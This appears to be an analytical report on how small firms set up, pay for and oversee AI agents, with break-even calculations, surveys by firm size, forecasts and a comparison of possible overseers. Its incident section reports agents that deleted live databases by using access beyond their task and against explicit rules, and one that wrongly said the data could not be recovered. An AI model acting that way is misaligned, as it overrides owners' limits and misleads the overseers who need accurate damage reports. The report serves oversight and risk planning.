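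These differences are small, and the test assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. The evidence so far best fits small firms following large ones at a roughly steady distance, rather than catching up rapidly or being left out. However, it mostly concerns basic use. The Atlanta Fed's survey found that language models were more widely used in the largest firms, but about equally common in all other size classes. For AI in general, firms with 100 to 249 employees were also ahead of smaller ones. If AI follows the same path as the internet, nearly every small firm will soon have a chatbot, but firms will differ in whether they connect AI to their orders, stock and accounts.

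## What it takes to put an AI agent to work in a small firm

A company of 15 people that builds and fits shop counters might receive ten supplier invoices by email in a typical week. For each one, the bookkeeper finds the original order, compares prices and quantities with the delivery note, works out which job the materials were for, and enters the invoice in the accounting software so that the owner can approve payment. An AI agent could do most of that work, but somebody would have to set it up and look after it.

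### Setting up an agent for supplier invoices

The hours in the table are assumptions for a firm with reasonably orderly records. The last two columns show the obstacle a small firm would face at the same point in a robot project, and what happens to that obstacle when the firm uses an agent.

| Step | Set-up hours | Obstacle with a robot | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | 5 | Finding a suitable job that will last | Shrinks |
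| Writing instructions | 8 | Programming, and recording what skilled staff know | Programming disappears, recording stays |
| Connecting accounts and records | 12 | Fixtures, conveyors and controls | Shrinks if the records are digital |
| Setting permissions | 3 | Proving that the robot can't injure anyone | Injury risk disappears, other damage stays possible |
| Testing | 12 | Trial runs that stop production | Lost production disappears, need for evidence stays |
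| Checking results | 0 | Inspecting finished parts | Stays |
| Repairing the set-up | 0 | Reprogramming for each new product | Shrinks, but software changes cause new work |

**Choosing the task.** The owner doesn't need a large contract to justify buying an AI tool, because the firm can cancel the subscription if the invoices stop coming. The owner can try the tool on ten old invoices in an afternoon. In interviews for DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a British government study, micro and small businesses often chose AI tools by trial and error, while larger ones calculated the return first. Trial and error makes sense when a trial takes little time and money, but it favours uses the owner has already heard of.

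Invoices are a good first task because they arrive often, have a right answer that the bookkeeper can check, and leave time to correct mistakes before any money moves. Pricing a job for a new customer is less suitable because only the owner can judge the result. Many firms seem to struggle to find a first use. Using a survey by the development bank KfW, *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand* (Zimmermann, 2026) found that small and mid-sized German firms were especially likely to use AI if they got ideas from trade journals, fairs, websites and advisory services. Zimmermann takes this as a sign that identifying a practical application is a central hurdle.

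The firm can write the agent's instructions in ordinary language, so it doesn't need a programmer. But the bookkeeper has to explain things that nobody has written down. For example, the timber merchant charges a deposit on pallets and refunds it a month later, the glass supplier puts three jobs on one invoice, and the owner ignores price differences of less than €20 but wants to see anything larger. The bookkeeper may not think of some of these until the agent gets them wrong.

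Older invoice-reading software often needed a template for each supplier's layout, much as a robot needs a program for each part. A language model can usually read a layout it hasn't seen before, so a new supplier adds much less work than a new part does for a robot in high-mix, low-volume production.

**Connecting accounts and records.** The agent has to read the invoices, orders and delivery notes and create entries in the accounts. If the firm uses a popular online accounting package, there may be a ready-made connection. If the owner writes orders in a notebook and the fitters leave delivery notes in the van, the firm first has to change how it keeps records, and 12 hours won't be enough. Zimmermann notes that automated invoice processing needs more integration with a firm's existing IT than generating text does.

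Eastwood's *The who, what, and where of AI adoption in America* reports a similar point from the economist Kristina McElheran. AI can take over a single task, whereas enterprise software depends on completely different workflows. But once AI takes over a task, the rest of the business has to keep pace. In the example, the fitters have to photograph each delivery note on the day it arrives, or the agent will have nothing to compare the invoice with.

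In the DSIT survey, 65% of the British businesses that used agents in early 2025 had bought a ready-made system, 12% had developed or adapted one themselves and 10% had outsourced the work. These percentages are rough because only 59 businesses answered. A local IT company could set up agents for a small firm, as an integrator does with robots, but the firm would then depend on that company for repairs.

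**Setting permissions.** A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but Deutsche Telekom points out that an agent that places an order or changes data affects the business directly. The counter maker could let its agent read one mailbox and the order list and create draft entries, but not approve payments or change a supplier's bank details. Setting these limits takes little time if the accounting software offers separate rights for each action. In some small firms, however, everyone shares one administrator login, and an agent using it could do anything the owner can.

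**Testing.** The firm's books already contain the right answers for past invoices, so it can run the agent on 100 of them and compare the entries, without stopping work or wasting material. But 100 invoices are weak evidence. If the agent makes mistakes independently at rate p, the chance of n flawless results is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate reasonably compatible with a perfect test, about 3/n. After 100 flawless invoices, the true error rate could still be 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 flawless invoices, or about six years' worth.

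**Checking results.** The bookkeeper compares each draft entry with the invoice before the owner pays it, so checking replaces some of the typing. Among the British AI users, 84% reported at least some human input or checking, and 67% reported a significant amount. Checking is the only step in the table that takes longer as the number of tasks grows, so whether the agent saves money depends on how long checking takes.

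**Repairing the set-up.** A robot repeats its program until someone changes it, but outside companies can change the software an agent depends on without asking the firm. The accounting provider may change how its software connects to the agent, or the AI company may replace the model. A new model could be better on average and still handle pallet deposits wrongly. If the firm keeps its 100 test invoices, it can rerun them after each change, but an employee has to notice the change and look into any new mistakes.

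### The break-even number of tasks

The agent pays for its set-up once the firm has done more than

n* = H / (s − c)

tasks, where H is the set-up time, s is the time the agent saves on each task, and c is the time an employee spends checking it. Suppose that set-up takes 40 hours, the agent saves 20 minutes and checking takes 8. The net saving is 12 minutes a task, so the firm recovers its 2,400 minutes of set-up after 200 tasks. At 10 tasks a week that takes 20 weeks. At 500 a week it takes about two working days.

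| Checking time per task | Tasks to break even | At 10 a week | At 500 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 133 | 13 weeks | 1.3 working days |
| 8 minutes | 200 | 20 weeks | 2 working days |
| 14 minutes | 400 | 40 weeks | 4 working days |
| 18 minutes | 1,200 | 120 weeks | 12 working days |
| 20 minutes | Never | Never | Never |

If checking takes 20 minutes, the firm gains nothing on any task, so no number of tasks can make up for the set-up. This could easily happen with work that an employee can check only by redoing it. Faster checking helps even a firm with few tasks, since cutting it from 14 minutes to 8 halves the number of tasks needed to break even.

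At €40 an hour, 40 hours of staff time cost €1,600, less than 1% of the €200,000 robot installation in the earlier example. A firm therefore needs far less output to justify an agent than a robot. But hours can be scarcer than money in a small firm. If only the owner can do the set-up and has two spare hours a week, the set-up will take 20 weeks, and the 20-week payback period will start only after that. A larger company could give the job to one employee for a week.

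The firm also needs enough tasks each year to justify the agent's upkeep and subscription. Suppose repairs and retesting take 20 hours a year, and the subscription costs €600, equivalent to another 15 hours. If each task saves 12 minutes, the firm needs 175 tasks a year, or between three and four a week, to break even on these. The 10 weekly invoices are well above that minimum, but many of the jobs that interrupt an owner's week come up less often. A second type of task can take less time to set up if it uses the same connections and permissions. If that saves 15 hours of setup, the firm would recover the remaining setup time after 125 tasks.

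Large firms gain a further advantage if they can safely stop checking every result. A company with 500 invoices a week collects 3,000 checked results in six weeks. If all of them are correct, it might decide to check only one invoice in ten, which cuts average checking time from 8 minutes to 48 seconds and raises the net saving per invoice from 12 minutes to about 19. The 15-person firm would need about six years to collect the same evidence, by which time the model would have changed. High volume made robots more worthwhile by spreading the cost of installation, and it can make agents more worthwhile by letting a firm reduce its checking sooner. The small firm could avoid the wait if the software provider tested the agent on thousands of customers' invoices and published the error rate, although those tests might not cover features of the firm's own invoices, such as pallet deposits.

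### Which obstacles European firms report

The example suggests that a firm's records and know-how matter more than the price of the AI. The European Union's yearly survey of firms' use of technology provides some support for this. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used its results for 24 industries in 15 countries between 2021 and 2025. They tested whether AI was less common in industries where more firms named a particular obstacle, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and between industries.

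The researchers sorted eight obstacles into three groups. The first is excessive cost. The second is privacy, ethics and legal uncertainty. The third, which they call "mismatch", covers poor data, a lack of expertise, incompatibility with existing equipment and AI not being useful to the business. Their main measure of extensive adoption is the share of firms using at least three kinds of AI. The figures below give the change in that share, in standard deviations, when an obstacle becomes one standard deviation more common.

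| Obstacle | 2021–2024 average | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | −0.11* | +0.02 |
| Privacy, ethics and legal uncertainty | −0.16* | +0.07 |
| Data, expertise, compatibility and usefulness | +0.03 | −0.27* |

*\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

In the earlier years, adoption was lower where more firms worried about cost or the law. By 2025 those links had disappeared, and adoption was lower where firms lacked suitable data, skills or systems. Cette and colleagues interpret this as a normal progression, in which firms first hesitate over an unfamiliar technology and then discover what they need to use it productively. If the two periods' estimates are independent, chance is unlikely to explain the shift towards problems with data, skills or systems, but it could explain the change for cost.

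The declining role of cost is best read as a decline in the importance of the purchase price. The work of integrating AI may still hold firms back, but be recorded under other survey answers. A manager who can't spare 40 hours to connect the accounts might tick "lack of expertise" rather than "too costly", and the researchers acknowledge that the answers overlap in this way. They also suggest that AI companies have been selling below cost to win customers, in which case prices could rise again.

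The study is less informative about small firms than its subject suggests. It uses averages for whole industries, so it can't show whether the firms that lacked data were the ones that didn't use AI. The survey leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees. Average firm size made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for country and industry, but that doesn't rule out a gap between small and large firms in the same industry. The survey also counts technologies such as text mining and speech recognition, not agents.

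The causation could also be reversed, because firms may notice that they lack expertise only after they start using AI. The researchers tried to address this by replacing each country's reported obstacles with the average from other countries, and their results hardly changed. They couldn't separate the effects of data, expertise and compatibility problems, because industries that reported one usually reported the others.

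The results agree with what British firms reported. In the DSIT survey, businesses were more likely to face significant barriers with agents (32%) than with text generation (18%). ONS, the UK's statistics office, found in June 2026 that a lack of expertise was among the most common barriers to AI. Firms with 100 to 249 employees reported it most often, at about 18%. The smallest firms may lack expertise just as much but report it less because they have not yet tried anything that requires it.

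### Field experiments in small businesses

Experiments that assign AI help at random can show what it does for an ordinary small firm, which surveys can't. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports the best-known early trial, which covered 640 business owners in Kenya. Some of them, chosen at random, could use WhatsApp to question an AI adviser that ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023. The adviser had no detectable average effect on business performance. Owners whose businesses were already doing well tended to gain, while those who had been struggling tended to do worse.

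The Kenyan trial is now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable. It also tested advice, so the owner had to ask a useful question, judge the answer and do the work. An agent can do some of that work, but the owner still has to choose a suitable task for it.

In a trial that tested that choice directly, Kim, Kim and Koning (*Mapping AI into Production*, 2026) gave 515 fast-growing startups access to advanced AI models, credits to use them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, which gave them examples of where to use it. The other startups attended workshops on general business practices instead, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard).

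The startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower, and their demand for labour was unchanged. One startup in the programme used a series of AI modules to replace jobs from dispatching and scheduling to bookkeeping and collecting payments. Another built a system that sorted contracts, checked compliance and priced bids, and went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks without hiring technical staff.

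This is strong evidence that finding the right uses is a separate obstacle, since the startups had enough tools and training. The size of the revenue gain is harder to apply to other firms because gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, and a few successes can raise an average a lot. If ninety firms earn €1,000 each and ten earn €20,000 each, doubling only the top ten's revenue raises the average by 69%.

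Startups are also unusual small firms, with few old records to connect, few habits to change, and founders who joined a programme to experiment. The counter maker has 15 people with established jobs and customers waiting for their counters. Its owner might still learn from seeing how a similar workshop organised its work, and might realise that the invoice agent could also update the cost of each job and warn of late deliveries.

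Trials with more typical firms are under way. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is working with an organisation that helps small and medium-sized firms adopt digital technology, to test whether AI tools or support with implementation help firms that want to use AI better. *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (2025) registers a trial of AI Klub, a structured training programme, which began in October 2024 and was due to end in February 2026. A third trial, *AI Adoption*, led by researchers at Stanford and University College London, is due to run until the end of 2027. If tools alone help as much as tools with hands-on support, the shortage of time and skills in small firms will matter less than the survey answers suggest.

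### Agent use by firm size

Many surveys don't count AI agents separately, so it is still hard to find out how many small firms use them. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that among businesses using AI, 28.2% used "virtual agents or chat bots", a category that includes both an agent that enters invoices and a chat window that gives opening hours.

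In the DSIT survey, 7% of British businesses with AI used agents between February and May 2025. Only 16% of businesses with at least five employees used AI at all, so about 1% of businesses that size used agents. Few of the managers interviewed could explain what an agent was, so some may have had one without knowing it, or called something else an agent. The survey is also old by the standards of this technology.

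In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents in organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion reported scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. In smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%. Of the larger organisations, 64% were scaling chatbots across the organisation, compared with 39% of the smaller ones.

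The size gap in agent use therefore widened in a year when the technology improved rapidly. But an organisation with $900 million in revenue counts as smaller in this survey and may have thousands of employees, so the figures don't show what firms of 15 people are doing. They are better evidence that very large companies are pulling ahead of everyone else.

Surveys of small firms by companies that sell services to them give much higher figures. A survey by Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, included 195 leaders of American firms with 10 to 99 employees, TechInformed reports. Of these, 34% were piloting agents to automate workflows, and 27% were already scaling them for data analysis. The Census Bureau finds that fewer than three in ten firms of that size use any AI, so the Upwork respondents can't be typical. Only 69% of them were confident that their leadership team agreed on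 what an agent is.

In Germany, Bitkom (2026) found that half of the 102 technology startups it surveyed used autonomous agents in their own operations. The sample is small and not representative, but it shows that being small doesn't prevent a firm from using agents if its staff know the technology and most of its work is already digital.

Zimmermann's German figures for 2022 to 2024 don't count agents either, but they break down AI use by both technology and firm size. The closest categories to the invoice agent are reading documents and automating workflows.

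| AI technology | Under 5 staff | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50 or more | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition or generation | 5% | 4% | 5% | 6% | 1.2 |
| Text or speech generation | 13% | 14% | 21% | 25% | 1.9 |
| Workflow automation and decision support | 5% | 5% | 7% | 12% | 2.4 |
| Text recognition and analysis | 9% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 2.6 |
| Data analysis | 2% | 3% | 4% | 7% | 3.5 |

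The gap is generally wider for technologies that have to work with a firm's own documents and data. Size may not be the direct cause, since Zimmermann found that a firm's digital know-how, spending on digital technology and record of innovation mattered more than its number of employees. Larger firms have more of all three, but a small firm with a graduate who enjoys setting up software may still be ahead of a much bigger competitor.

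### Three forecasts

**The robot lag repeats.** The best argument for this forecast is that much of what delayed robots also applies to AI agents. An owner still has to find the time, choose a task, put employees' knowledge into words and test the result. The effort is fixed, so it is a greater burden for a firm with few tasks. CAD was also software that became much cheaper, and large plants still adopted it first. The widening gap in the McKinsey survey fits this forecast.

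A temporary loss could also deter small firms. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 to study AI in American manufacturing, and found that it reduced productivity and profits at first but raised them later. A firm with little cash may not survive long enough to benefit, or may give up first. But the losses were concentrated in older firms, not specifically small ones, and that kind of AI changed how factories made things. If an invoice agent failed for a month, the counter maker would lose some of the bookkeeper's time and little else.

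The weakness of this forecast is that an AI agent costs less to set up than earlier automation did. A lag of decades made sense when a firm had to make 50,000 parts a year to justify the set-up cost, but it is much less likely when 200 invoices are enough, unless small firms' owners never try.

**Small firms catch up or lead.** Software providers could do most of the set-up once and sell the result to thousands of firms. If a ready-made agent in the accounting software cuts set-up from 40 hours to 4, the break-even number falls from 200 tasks to 20, or two weeks of invoices. An owner can also approve in a day a change that would take a large company months of meetings. Agents can also supply skills that a small firm couldn't hire. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* found that 31% of small and medium-sized firms used generative AI, and firms reported that it helped make up for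 skill gaps and labour shortages.

New firms may raise AI use among small businesses even if existing firms don't change their habits. JPMorganChase found that newer American small businesses were more likely than earlier ones to use AI from the start. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compared local areas before and after the release of ChatGPT, and found that more small firms and fewer large ones opened in the areas with the most AI expertise. This may be because founders needed fewer people and less capital. However, these areas could also have attracted small startups for other reasons, such as investors' sudden interest in AI.

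Adoption has also been slightly faster than firms expected. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 20–23% of American firms told the U.S. Census Bureau that they expected to use AI within six months, and by early November 25% were using it. This is encouraging for the second forecast, but the figures mostly reflect basic use.

**Basic use evens out while deep use stays with large firms.** In this forecast, AI follows the path of the internet, and mainly large firms give agents access to their orders, stock and accounts. Large firms are more likely to keep these records in connected systems, and their volume lets them test agents properly and check fewer results. An industry's earlier investment in management and organisation predicted extensive AI use much more strongly in the 2025 European data than in the results for 2021 to 2025 as a whole, which suggests that deeper use depends on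 how firms organise their work.

Most business use of AI is still basic. IAB's *Art des betrieblichen Einsatzes von KI* (2026) reports that in 90% of the German establishments with generative AI, staff used publicly available models. Only 16% had bought a model trained on their own data, and 6% had developed one. TechInformed cites a Goldman Sachs survey of 1,256 participants in the bank's small-business programme, in which 76% used AI but only 14% had fully embedded it in their core operations.

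British data provide the best evidence against this forecast. In June 2026, ONS found that 28% of firms with fewer than 10 employees used AI, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more. But among firms that used AI, 17% of the smallest used it extensively, compared with 9% of the largest. These figures imply that about 5% of all the smallest firms and 4% of all the largest used AI extensively, which is practically no gap. "Extensive" may mean different things in small and large firms, since a firm of four needs only a few enthusiasts to reach it. Large firms were also often unsure how much AI their staff used, and ONS treats these answers as early indications.

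The forecasts make different predictions for the next several years:

| What to measure | The robot lag repeats | Small firms catch up or lead | Basic use evens out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using any AI | Small firms stay far behind | Gap closes | Gap closes |
| Firms with agents that can change their records | Small firms stay far behind | Gap closes or reverses | Large firms stay well ahead |
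| Hours needed to set up an agent | Fall slowly | Fall to a few hours for most tasks | Fall mainly for standard tasks |
| Sales per worker in the same industry | Large firms' lead grows | Large firms' lead shrinks | Large firms' lead grows even among AI users |

Bonney and colleagues found that American firms that had put AI into their business functions were more likely to have shrinking workforces. Employees' own use of AI for particular tasks was not linked to shrinking workforces once the researchers accounted for use in business functions. If use in business functions remains concentrated in large firms, job losses linked to AI should be concentrated there too.

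At the end of 2026, the third forecast fits the evidence best, though only slightly. Even very small American firms now commonly use AI, which is evidence against a full repeat of the lag seen with robots. But in the German figures and the McKinsey survey, larger firms are ahead in the uses that need more integration. This judgement could prove wrong if later surveys confirm the ONS result.

Ready-made agents could also make deep use easy for some tasks but not others. Every firm receives invoices, so a provider can design one agent for all of them, and the counter maker may eventually get it with its accounting software. But pricing a shop counter depends on the firm's own timber, tools and fitters. If small firms begin to use agents for such firm-specific work as often as large firms do, the second forecast will be right.

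## Who oversees AI agents in small firms

Checking the invoice agent's entries, which the counter maker's bookkeeper does, is only part of overseeing it. Someone also has to decide which accounts the agent can reach, keep a record of what it did, notice when it goes wrong, and be able to stop it and undo the damage. A typical division of these jobs might look like this:

| Job | Firm of 15 | Firm of 5,000 |
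|---|---|---|
| Setting permissions | The owner, often by accepting the software's defaults | An IT security team, with the department that uses the agent |
| Reviewing output | The bookkeeper, between other work | Accounts staff, with auditors sampling their checks |
| Keeping records | Nobody, beyond what the software stores by itself | A team that decides what to log and for how long |
| Noticing failures | Whoever suffers first, perhaps an unpaid supplier | Monitoring software and staff on call |
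| Stopping and repairing | The owner stops it, and an outside company repairs it | Engineers on call |

Many large companies fall short of the right-hand column, and the small firm has some advantages. Its bookkeeper knows the glass supplier and would question a bill for three times the usual amount. Its owner can shut off the agent without asking anyone, whereas an accounts clerk in a company of 5,000 may not know which team runs its agent.

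Small firms are vulnerable because one person does several of these jobs. If the bookkeeper misunderstands how pallet deposits work, they will put the mistake into the agent's instructions and then approve the resulting entries. A full-time employee also works only about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so if an agent runs around the clock, a failure at a random moment has a 76% chance of starting when that employee is away. The firm can avoid much of this risk by running the agent only during office hours.

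Stopping an agent means withdrawing its access, for example by cancelling its login to the accounting software. Closing a window may not stop an agent that runs on the provider's servers, so the owner should find the setting for withdrawing access before there is an emergency.

### The fixed cost of oversight and the temptation to skip it

Apart from checking, much of oversight takes the same time however many invoices there are. Suppose the firm spends 26 hours a year reviewing permissions and the agent's records, and practising how to restore the accounts from a backup. With 10 invoices a week, that adds 3 minutes to each invoice and cuts the net saving from 12 minutes to 9. With 500 a week, it adds less than 4 seconds.

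The owner can save time immediately by skipping the checks. The agent then saves 20 minutes per invoice, so the firm recovers its set-up time after 120 invoices (12 weeks) instead of 200 (20 weeks). After that, skipping the checks still saves the bookkeeper 80 minutes a week.

Skipping some checks can be sensible. A check is worth its cost, k, if

p × d × L > k

where p is the chance that the agent makes an error, d is the share of errors that the check catches, and L is the cost of an error that nobody catches. Eight minutes of the bookkeeper's time costs €5.33. If the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong and the check catches 90% of the errors, checking pays only when an error would cost more than about €590. A mistake on a €60 invoice for screws will rarely cost that much, but a mistake on a €4,000 delivery of glass might. The firm could therefore check every large invoice and a sample of the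 small ones.

However, the owner doesn't know the error rate. If it is 1%, an owner who checks the first 50 invoices over five weeks and then stops has a 60% chance of having seen no errors. The formula also works poorly for rare disasters. Comparing entries with invoices won't prevent an agent from deleting the accounts. To guard against that, the firm needs limits on the agent's access and a separate backup, and neither costs much more for 500 invoices a week than for 10.

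### Surveys of policies, training and responsibility

In May 2026, about one in ten workers at small American businesses said they had been offered formal AI training, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI, Most to Boost Productivity* (2026). The survey randomly sampled 1,070 people at businesses with 2 to 499 employees. Half of the respondents used AI at work, so even if every offer of training went to an AI user, about four in five users had not been offered any.

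The lack of training will be a bigger problem if agents become common. For now, most of these workers use AI for drafting, summarising and brainstorming, and can read the result before they use it. Only 6% of the AI users said they automated workflows with minimal human involvement. In Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses*, 73% of participants in the bank's small-business programme said they would benefit from more training and resources.

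Owners and workers give different accounts of who leads AI adoption. Among the workers, 19% said adoption had been driven mostly by employees exploring tools on their own, and 11% said mostly by guidance from the organisation. Of the 750 owners and operators who answered a similar question in *Ipsos and U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation Survey Questionnaire* (Fwu and Cosar, 2026), 29% said leadership had mostly driven adoption, 19% said employees had, and 26% said both had equally. The two surveys covered different businesses, but owners may well believe they have given directions that their staff never noticed. Neither question covered who would have to stop an AI system that went wrong.

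Written AI policies seem to be less common than AI use. In HR Partner's *The State of AI in Small Business HR*, a 2026 survey of small and medium-sized businesses in the United States, Britain and Australia, 80% of personnel teams used AI but only 23% had a formal policy. HR Partner sells personnel software, and firms with a personnel team are larger than most, so these percentages are a poor guide to a workshop of 15 people.

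Responsibility for AI policy seems to depend mainly on the organisation's size, according to Templeton, who describes a survey by the marketing agency Brafton. The usual candidates are the IT department, the legal team and the executives, but a firm of 15 people generally has no IT department or legal team. *How to Write an AI Policy for Your Business*, a guide on a business IT blog, suggests the owner, the IT manager or an operations lead for a business of 50. It also cites a survey by the consultancy BCG in which half of organisations lacked clear governance for teams that mix people and AI, so the problem isn't confined to small firms.

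The Census Bureau has evidence that some employees use AI without their managers' knowledge, but that evidence combines firms of every size, so it doesn't show whether this is more common in small ones. An owner who shares an office with three employees may see what is on their screens, but a small firm is less likely to have software that records which websites its staff visit.

None of these figures compares firms of 15 people with firms of 500 on written policies, training, named responsibility or hidden AI use. The Chamber Foundation splits AI use by size (43% at businesses with 2 to 9 employees and 59% at those with 100 to 249), but not training. The fixed cost of oversight makes it plausible that small firms supervise AI less closely, but these surveys don't test whether they do.

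### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings and payments. On a Friday afternoon in April 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using Cursor, an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the company's system when its login details failed. To fix the problem, it deleted a storage volume that held the company's live database. The deletion took about nine seconds, as Leib reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026).

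The agent had far more access than its task required. Crane, the founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found an access key in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. Railway offered keys with narrower access, but its set-up process didn't make that choice obvious, and this key had the widest access available.

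Crane noticed and was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The ordinary backups were in the deleted volume, so the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

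Railway kept another set of backups elsewhere in case of a disaster at its data centre. Its chief executive told ABC News that staff restored the data within 30 minutes of reaching Crane, and PocketOS had all of it back by Sunday. Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. The agent sent its command by another route, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since added the same delay there.

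PocketOS had written rules telling the agent not to run destructive commands, but these were only instructions to the model, and the access key determined what it could do. Reviewing the agent's work wouldn't have helped either, because nobody can review and reverse a decision in nine seconds. A key with narrower permissions would probably have prevented the loss, and a recent backup stored elsewhere would have shortened the disruption.

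The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Crane called this a confession. But a model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is true, so the record of the command the agent sent is better evidence.

An earlier case shows why an owner shouldn't rely on an agent's report of the damage. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent said the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and got it back, according to Vanlightly's *Remediation*. Replit's chief executive offered a refund and said the company would separate test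 databases from live ones, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

Two cases can't show how often agents do this kind of damage. Both became famous partly because the owners work in technology and wrote about them online. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib, which probably helped get the hosting company's attention. A counter maker with the same problem might not have known whom to call.

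### What changes when someone is responsible for safety

An experiment with AI agents suggests that naming one person to be responsible can have a large effect. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, in which every member was a copy of the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. It could not meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445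 per patient.

With the three models with the widest gaps, the teams' programs caught 35 to 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. With two less capable models, the gaps were only about 1 and 5 points. Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The table gives the average gain over an ordinary team across all five models.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
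|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 |
| Written safety specification | 15* |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24* |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26* |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32* |

*\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

The safety lead had to make sure the finished program was safe, and was allowed to change any part of it. Making every programmer personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work.

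The main reason seems to be that agents in teams kept to their own part of the job. They were less likely to test the whole program, discover that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. Psychologists have described something similar in people, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

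The results were weaker in a second task, in which the agents built a system to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The gap there was 3 to 17 points. A safety lead alone helped with some models but not others. Combining the lead with a written specification was again the most reliable, though with one model it closed only part of the gap.

The experiment used models from one company and tasks that forced a trade-off, so the safer teams also spent more on treatment. It didn't test human overseers, but it suggests that asking everyone to watch the agent isn't enough, and that one person should check the whole result, including handoffs between employees, and have the authority to change it.

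A firm with a single invoice agent avoids the problems of a team of agents. The counter maker may face them later if it buys separate agents for invoices, scheduling and customer emails, each from a different supplier. A delivery date might then be wrong in all three systems without any one supplier being at fault.

### Six possible overseers

| Overseer | Reason to take care | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
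| Owner | Bears the loss | Has little time and gains directly from skipping checks |
| Untrained employee | Will have to clear up the mistakes | May miss a plausible error or hesitate to stop the agent |
| Outside IT provider | Wants to keep the contract | Doesn't know the firm's business |
| AI vendor, through default limits | Loses customers after a well-known failure | Also wants the product to be quick and easy to use |
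| Insurer | Pays for some of the losses | Sees little of the firm between renewals |
| Another AI system | None of its own, though its seller wants to keep customers | May make the same mistakes as the agent |

**The owner** is the only one of the six who can decide how much risk the business should take, so the owner should set the permissions and approve payments. The owner is less suited to daily checking, because an urgent order will usually seem more important than checking another invoice after dozens of correct ones.

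An employee such as the bookkeeper is better placed to check the work because they know what the entries should look like. But a good bookkeeper doesn't necessarily know how agents fail. An agent can write a neat explanation for a wrong entry, and someone without training may then assume the entry is right. The employee also needs explicit permission to stop the agent, especially if the owner wanted to use it.

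An outside IT provider can spread its expertise over many customers, as an integrator does with robots. If overseeing an agent takes 26 hours a year per firm, a specialist who works 1,560 hours can look after 60 firms. At a salary of €70,000, that comes to about €1,170 per firm, much less than employing a specialist directly. The provider can limit the agent's access, keep records and test the backups, but it doesn't know the firm's work well enough to tell whether timber was ordered for the café counter or the chemist's. It also has an incentive to do too little if it charges a fixed annual fee, or more than necessary if it charges by the hour. A provider with access to 60 firms' systems can also make the same mistake in all of them.

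**The vendor's default limits** protect firms that have no policy, no training and no one watching. Delaying deletion by 48 hours uses some of the vendor's storage but is free for the customer. Railway and Replit each announced such protections only after a customer's data loss had become public, which suggests that vendors don't always see the need beforehand. Defaults work best for actions that are dangerous in any firm, such as deleting a database, because a vendor can't know that a particular owner wants to see any price difference above €20.

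An insurer could refuse to cover losses from agents unless the firm keeps separate backups and has a person approve payments. That would give owners a financial reason to take precautions they might otherwise put off. But if a small firm pays €1,000 a year in premiums, the insurer can't afford to send an inspector, so it will probably rely on a questionnaire. Even honest answers can become outdated if the owner later gives the agent wider access.

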